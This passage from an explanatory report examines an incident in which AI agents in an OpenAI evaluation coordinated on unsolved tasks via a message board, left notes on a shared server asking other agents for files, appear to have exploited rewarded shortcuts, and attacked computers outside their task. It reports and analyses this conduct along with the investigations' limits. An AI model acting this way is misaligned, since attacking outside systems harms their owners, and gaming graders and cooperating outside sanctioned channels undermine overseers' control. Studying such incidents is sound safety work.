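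The pattern of participation fits this explanation. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

The cooperation seems to have a similar origin. In May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on a shared server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this over to situations where the tool was switched off. Training then rewarded some of the improvised cooperation.

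None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. OpenAI relied on its own review of the agents' written reasoning, and did not report retraining the model without the rewarded shortcuts to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR's investigators had six days on site, used AI agents for much of their analysis, and had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. In early results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use, instead of the minimal setup from the evaluation. The model could have a habit that clear instructions can override, or it could be seeking reward and have taken the instructions as a sign of what the grader wanted. Either explanation fits such a large drop better than a fixed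 desire to break into things does, but OpenAI's test does not distinguish between the two.
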